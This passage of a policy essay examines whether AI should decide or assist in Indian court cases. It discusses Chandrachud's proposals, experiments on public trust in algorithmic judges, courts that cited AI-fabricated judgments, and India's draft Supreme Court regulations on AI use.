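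Vos objects to compulsion on legal grounds. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal", and he thinks an AI can probably never be one, though he acknowledges that others disagree. He adds that even if he is wrong, the right to a human decision is so deeply rooted that only legislation could change it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which India has ratified, uses similar language about tribunals, so an Indian scheme would raise a similar question.

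One of the first uses Vos foresees is close to Chandrachud's accident scheme. In an earlier speech, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *What a difference a year makes*, Vos says an AI could assess personal injury damages in a couple of minutes, while a claimant might wait two years for a court hearing. Vos's rule would still exclude half of Chandrachud's plan, because the insurer has no choice. Parliament might get round this by making acceptance of AI awards a condition of an insurance licence, but insurers that had to consent to stay in business would hardly be consenting freely.

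Consent would also do little for cheque-bounce cases. A debtor who cannot pay gains from every month of delay and has no reason to agree to an instant decision. The people most likely to agree are those who do not dispute the debt. Courts can handle their cases without AI by following the example of Delhi's traffic courts.

The American law professor Eugene Volokh would let AI decide cases without consent if it were good enough. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he proposes that a panel of experts compare opinions written by software with opinions written by human judges, without knowing which are which. If the panel found the software's opinions at least as persuasive, he sees no good reason not to use it as a judge. He does not think it matters whether the program understands anything, just as a patient need not care how a machine reached a correct diagnosis.

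Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who argues before the US Supreme Court, tried something like this in *In AI We Trust, Part II* (2024). He gave the briefs in 37 Supreme Court cases to Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus, which reached the same result as the court in 27. In the other ten, he often found the model more persuasive than the court. Models have improved a great deal since then, so doubts about their legal reasoning are now a poor reason to dismiss Volokh's argument.

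His test suits appeals better than trials like Ravi's. By the time a case reaches the US Supreme Court, other courts have usually settled the facts and skilled lawyers have set out both sides. In a magistrate's court, the dispute is about the facts, and one party may have no lawyer. An opinion can describe persuasively a payment that never happened, and a panel reading only the opinion would not notice. A fair test for cheque cases would give software and magistrates the same complete record, including the oral evidence, and would include cases in which the truth came out later. Even if the software decided every case correctly, Chandrachud's argument that the person who decides must be answerable for the decision would still apply.

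### Whether people would think it fair

An accurate system could still fail if litigants thought it unfair and refused to accept its decisions. *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2023) compared attitudes to algorithmic and human judges in two experiments with 1,822 people. Participants recognized that an algorithmic judge would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to go to court before one. They trusted the algorithm less in emotionally complex cases than in simple or only technically difficult ones. This fits the distinction Chandrachud drew between bounced cheques and evictions.

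Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, also found that people considered human judges fairer than AI judges. The gap shrank when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret, and in some circumstances people rated it no less fair than a human. People preferred human judges mainly because they believed humans would be more accurate and thorough. Doubts about whether the judge had understood the litigant's point of view mattered less.

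That last result is awkward for Surya Kant, whose case relies heavily on empathy. If people prefer human judges mostly because they expect better decisions, good evidence about accuracy could change their minds. But the participants were judging imaginary disputes with nothing at stake for themselves, and none of them faced a wait for a magistrate like Asha's.

### Whether Chandrachud changed his mind

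A system that convicted Ravi without a judge would break the rule Chandrachud stated in November 2026, that "a human being decides and signs".

He may have dropped the exception. Prokerala reports that the first of his five tests was human oversight of "every decision", and it does not mention cheque cases. Between the two statements, the Supreme Court's AI Committee had published draft regulations that would bar automated adjudication, which may have given him a reason to change his view. He also made the December remark in answer to a question about other countries, so he may never have meant it as a settled proposal.

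The other reading is that the exception survives in a smaller form. His quoted words in December were about disputes and outcomes, and the phrase about AI being used to "decide" limited categories of case is the reporter's. He also asked then for systems that people could contest and that would enhance judgment rather than replace it. If he had Delhi's traffic courts in mind, software would check the dates and send Ravi a demand, which Ravi could pay, and a magistrate would hear the case if Ravi objected. An undisputed case would need no adjudication, so a judge would have no decision to sign.

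This second reading would make a sensible policy, but it does not fit everything he suggested. An accident award that binds an insurer against its will is a decision about liability that no judge would have made. The five tests, as Jha reports them, also contain no exception for routine cases. If we take him at his word, Chandrachud had by then given up on automated adjudication, even for bounced cheques.

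## Who really decides when AI assists the judge

A court can obey the rule that "a human being decides and signs" and still leave most of the thinking to software. If a magistrate signs 200 machine-drafted orders in a five-hour day, each order gets 90 seconds on average. Chandrachud's position therefore requires some way to distinguish judges who use AI for help from judges who only sign what it drafts.

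### How assistance can settle a case

Ravi's cheque case involves a dispute over what his ₹50,000 in cash paid for. Suppose a magistrate still decides the case, but AI prepares it.

The magistrate might start with a summary. In Bar and Bench's *Don't become an 'artificial lawyer'*, Justice Manuja, an Indian judge, says that judges of the Kerala High Court use an AI tool to summarise the pleadings and the entire case file. He wanted the same for his own court, with some cross-checking. In Ravi's case, the summary might accurately include the accused's claim of a part-payment and the complainant's denial, but omit that Asha never produced the older bill. A magistrate who hasn't read the file won't know to ask for the bill.

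A research tool then ranks the precedents. It might put the many rulings on the presumption against Ravi at the top and Chandrachud's own 2022 judgment on part-payments far down the list. Every case would be real, but the magistrate might never reach the one that could acquit Ravi. Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm* (2025) points out that nobody in court can know how SUPACE, the Supreme Court's experimental research system, prioritises cases. It also reports scholars' warnings that judges may come to see the system's suggestions as neutral, though these are warnings and not experimental findings. Judges can't see how a human assistant thinks either, but they can ask what the assistant left out and why.

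Translation errors are easy to spot when the result is absurd. Justice K. V. Viswanathan's first Supreme Court judgment began with "leave granted", meaning that the court had allowed an appeal to go ahead. In the Hindi version, this became approval of somebody's time off, according to Bar and Bench's *‘Leave granted’ became ‘Chutti swikriti’* (2026). A plausible error is more dangerous because an appeal judge working from the English text would not notice it. For example, if Ravi testifies in Hindi that he paid "for these goods" and the English record has "for goods", his evidence now fits Asha's story as well as his own.

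Finally, software drafts the order. If it works from the faulty summary, the order may repeat the fault, and comparing the two won't reveal it. A magistrate who has to write out the reasons for convicting Ravi may discover that they don't justify it. When the conviction is already drafted, the magistrate instead has to find a reason to reject it, with the next case waiting.

### Whether judges resist what they are shown

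Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Two of the experiments on judges described earlier are relevant to it, though neither gave judges a summary or draft written by a language model.

The effect of the sentence length planted in the file in Spamann's seven-country experiment suggests that judges find it hard to disregard a figure once they have seen it. An AI draft of a sentencing order would contain such a figure. The experiment did not test automation bias itself, though, because the planted figure did not come from a machine.

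The bail trial in Wisconsin is more reassuring. The judge presumably didn't just copy the risk score, since that would have led to worse decisions. But the score didn't improve the judge's accuracy either.

A judge can probably resist a score more easily than a summary. The judge in Wisconsin had both the case and the score, and could see when they conflicted. A summary often replaces the file, which leaves the judge nothing to compare it with. This suggests that the judge's signature is a weaker test of who decided than whether the judge had the means and time to find out that the machine was wrong.

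### Two judges who asked ChatGPT

Chandrachud's example of restraint was the bail case *Jaswinder Singh v. State of Punjab*. In March 2023 a judge of the Punjab and Haryana High Court stopped the hearing of a man charged with murder and asked ChatGPT about bail in cases where the assault involved cruelty. The judge refused bail and disclosed the question in his written order, according to DW. Chandrachud stressed that the judge had not used the answer in deciding the merits.

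The judge, Justice Chitkara, also said he had not relied on ChatGPT. But according to The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in the courtroom*, he asked it for a summary of the case law because he wondered whether he was leaning too heavily on his own "consistent view" that unusual cruelty should count against bail. That makes the line harder to draw than Chandrachud suggested. There was little point in asking unless a different answer could have made the judge think again, and if it could, ChatGPT had some part in the merits even though he kept his view.

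Even so, he was right to form a view before consulting ChatGPT, which gave him something to compare its answer with, and he was right to tell the parties. But ChatGPT was a poor choice of tool. Lawyers warned at the time that it invented facts, and his actual rulings would have been a better check on his habits.

The Colombian judge in Chandrachud's 2024 speech went further by quoting ChatGPT in his ruling. He had asked it about the autistic child's therapy fees, a question close to the one the court had to answer. Disclosing the reply was valuable because the parties could see and challenge it. But disclosure alone can't establish who decided, because the ruling would read much the same whether the judge had already found the answer in Colombian law or had taken it from the chatbot.

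### Judgments that did not exist

The Andhra Pradesh case began as an ordinary property dispute in which the plaintiffs wanted an injunction. The trial court appointed an advocate commissioner, a lawyer sent to inspect the land and record its physical features. When the defendants objected, the trial judge relied on four Supreme Court judgments that did not exist. Nidhi (2026) reports in *Use of AI-Generated Non-Existent Judgments Amounts to Judicial Misconduct* that the High Court recognised the problem, accepted that the junior civil judge had made the mistake in good faith, and upheld the order.

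The Supreme Court of India took a harsher view on 27 February 2026. Its order in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026) begins by explaining that the case raised institutional concern because of the process of adjudication, not the decision on the merits. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms It Misconduct* quotes the court as saying that relying on fake judgments was more than an error: "It would be a misconduct and legal consequence shall follow." The judges told the trial court not to proceed on the commissioner's report for the time being. They also sought the views of the government's senior law officers and the Bar Council of India, which regulates lawyers, and appointed Shyam Divan, a senior advocate, to assist them.

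In November 2026 Chandrachud described this as a holding that such decisions are misconduct, which is a little too strong. The order was interim, and the court said it had yet to examine the consequences and who should answer for them. SCC Online's *AI-generated fake precedents* uses the softer "may amount to misconduct".

The two courts disagreed about whether an order can stand when its legal basis turns out to be invented. Chandrachud's principle that the reasons must belong to the judge supports the Supreme Court's position, which I think is right because the defendants could not argue against rulings that no court had given. But if the word "misconduct" makes judges expect discipline for an honest mistake, they have a good reason not to mention that they used AI, and Justice Chitkara's candour would become rarer. The Andhra Pradesh case also shows how little it means to have a human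 involved, since a human judge signed that order.

### Real judgments with invented passages

Chandrachud's other example was a tribunal whose orders cited genuine Supreme Court judgments but attributed made-up passages to them. Press Trust of India does not name the case, but it is probably *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, an insolvency dispute over Essel Infraprojects that the Supreme Court decided on 2 July 2026. The National Company Law Tribunal, which hears corporate insolvency cases, had relied on some citations that were entirely fictitious and others that carried fabricated extracts, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court declares zero tolerance to citing fake AI-generated judgments*.

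The bank swore that its lawyers had not cited them and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The appellate tribunal then missed them. A rule aimed at lawyers, such as a requirement for parties to declare their use of AI, would not have caught material that came from the tribunal itself.

The Supreme Court of India set aside both tribunals' orders and told the first tribunal to decide the case again, preferably within two weeks. A decision based on fake precedents was "no decision in the eyes of law", according to IANS's *SC Zero Tolerance for AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (2026). In its judgment, *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), the court still resolved to adopt AI to aid adjudication while keeping "total and absolute control", with a human in the loop at every stage.

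Chandrachud explained in November why an invented passage is harder to catch than an invented case. Anyone can discover in 30 seconds that a law report does not exist, but "a real judgment with an invented paragraph will pass every casual check," Business Standard quotes him as saying. A clerk who looks up the case finds the right parties, court and date, and probably the right subject. The clerk will find the fake only by opening the judgment and looking for the quoted words, and a busy clerk who has just confirmed that the case is real has little reason to do that.

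Chandrachud wants a human to check every citation, but people are poor at checking quotations, which ordinary software does well. A program could compare each quoted passage with the official text and flag any that do not match, without using a language model. It would not catch a false paraphrase or a real passage quoted out of context, so someone would still have to read the case. But district judges are so overloaded that a rule that depends entirely on careful reading will often fail.

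An article in ThePrint argues that courts should strengthen their existing checks on outcomes instead of adding procedures for the use of AI. It accepts that the worry is real and mentions that the Manipur High Court used ChatGPT to research the functions of the state's Village Defence Forces. Appeals are the usual remedy for bad decisions, but in these two cases one appeal body missed the fakes and the other saw them and let the order stand. The parties had to go to the Supreme Court, which few litigants can afford.

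The warnings have not stopped the practice either. According to Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents*, the Supreme Court said on 26 March 2026 that the spread of fake judgments had reached epidemic proportions. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags AI-Generated Fake Judgments In Compilation Filed By Party* (2026) reports that in October, three months after declaring "zero tolerance", the court was dealing with suspected fakes in a compilation of cases filed for the appellants in another matter.

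### What the draft regulations would allow

The Supreme Court's AI Committee published its draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts on 3 June 2026. The Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026) moved the deadline for comments from 20 June to 15 July. The regulations were still a draft when Chandrachud spoke on 28 November. Once they are final, the Chief Justice of each High Court would choose when they take effect in the courts and tribunals below it.

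Regulation 4 states the principle Chandrachud wants, that AI must work "solely in an assistive capacity" and only judicial officers may determine questions of law, fact and justice. Regulation 20 prohibits any judgment, order or finding that comes from algorithmic decision-making "alone" or rests "solely" on AI-generated material. It also bars AI from adjudicating or sentencing without a human in the loop, and requires judges to treat AI output on such questions as advice and evaluate it independently.

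Much depends on the words "alone" and "solely", because a magistrate who skims what a machine has written and agrees with it has arguably not relied on the machine alone. The duty of independent evaluation is stricter, but the draft does not explain how anyone would show that a judge had met it.

Regulation 19 lists permitted uses, which need prior written approval. They include summaries, precedent searches and translation, so most of the tools in Ravi's case would be lawful. The list does not mention drafting judgments, but it isn't exhaustive, and a court could approve a drafting tool separately if it recorded its reasons. Regulation 16 prohibits tools that forecast the outcome of disputes. That would seem to bar courts from using a platform Justice Manuja described, which predicts from a police report whether a bail application will succeed.

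The draft leans towards adoption. Regulation 16 creates a presumption in favour of responsible use of AI and requires anyone who refuses or restricts a tool to give written reasons. The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association, whose members are the lawyers entitled to file cases there, urged more caution in its comments on the draft, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026).

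#### Checking the output

Regulation 8 makes the officer who uses AI solely accountable for the decision. Nobody could escape accountability for a "palpably incorrect, illegal, or harmful decision" by blaming a hallucination or a black box. The good faith that satisfied the High Court in the Andhra Pradesh case would therefore be a much weaker defence.

But the same regulation is less strict about checking than Chandrachud. He said that a human must check every citation and translation a machine produces. Regulation 8(3) calls for "reasonable care" to verify AI output, but lets the responsible officer waive verification for reasons recorded in writing.

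Courts seem to have little need for this exception. A separate clause already exempts administrative tools that the court's AI Secretariat has certified as reliable, so even without the exception nobody would have to check every automated hearing list. That leaves the exception covering mostly work that touches on adjudication, along with uncertified tools. Regulation 19 requires human verification of translations, and a court might hold that this specific rule overrides the general exception. But the regulation has no such rule for legal research, which is where the fake judgments came from. The simplest fix would be to exclude citations, quotations and translations from the exception.

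#### Keeping records

Chandrachud also wants a record of each use of AI. Regulation 37 requires every court to keep a register of approved systems, with their purposes, suppliers, audits and incidents. Because the register lists tools rather than each use of them, it would not show which tool summarised Ravi's file. Regulation 43 comes closer to such a record. It would require courts to declare their uses of AI on a set form and tell the parties when a tool materially assists in a way that may affect the proceedings.

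Neither record would capture a judge who quietly uses a chatbot at home. A ThePrint article describes such "shadow use" of unsanctioned tools and cites a global UNESCO survey in which 44 percent of judicial operators said they had used AI for work. The Indian share may differ.

Under regulation 39, each AI Secretariat would keep a database of incidents, recording their causes, consequences and remedies, and High Courts would share what they learned. If the first tribunal to discover an invented passage reported it, other courts could search for the same passage. But somebody has to notice the error first, so the database will undercount the mistakes that Chandrachud considers hardest to catch. Outside experts would have trouble finding those mistakes, because regulation 38 requires in-house audits and forbids courts from sharing source code or data with third parties for audits elsewhere.

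#### His own exception

Regulation 20 would bar the automated cheque-bounce decisions Chandrachud suggested in 2025 if a court ran the scheme and no judge reviewed the result. Even a routine order that Ravi must pay ₹200,000 is a judicial outcome. The Chief Justice could not waive the ban, because regulation 56 excludes regulation 20 from the power to relax the rules. The ban would also apply to the instant accident awards if a tribunal issued them.

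Three routes would stay open. Software could draft the order for a magistrate to evaluate and sign. An insurer could use AI to make settlement offers outside court, where the regulations do not apply. And Parliament could authorise automated decisions by statute, because regulation 54 gives way to any inconsistent law. The first is the most likely to cause trouble, because it would satisfy the wording of the draft regulations even if the magistrate had only 90 seconds for each order, and the debtor could not prove that nobody had thought about the case.

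#### The changes he asked for

Chandrachud named three areas that needed attention before the regulations became final, including training and a way for litigants to challenge AI-related errors such as mistranslations. Prokerala reports that he also argued in the speech for sovereign legal databases and AI models developed in India, but does not list this among the three.

Regulation 49 of the draft already provides for training judges, advocates and court staff who are "required to use or interact with" AI, and the syllabus includes hallucinations. A judge who tries a chatbot on their own initiative might fall outside that wording, though they probably need the training most.

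The draft falls further short on his request for a way to challenge errors. Regulation 52 lets a party apply to the court for a remedy when a use of AI prohibited by regulation 20 has caused harm. Translation is a permitted use, so if an approved tool garbled Ravi's evidence, he could not apply under that rule, however serious the consequences. He could still appeal, or complain to the national body that the draft would create, but that body could only recommend action. High Courts may also set up wider complaint procedures, though the draft does not require them to. A right to have a person retranslate any disputed passage, before judgment and at the court's expense, would cost little and would help litigants who cannot afford an appeal.
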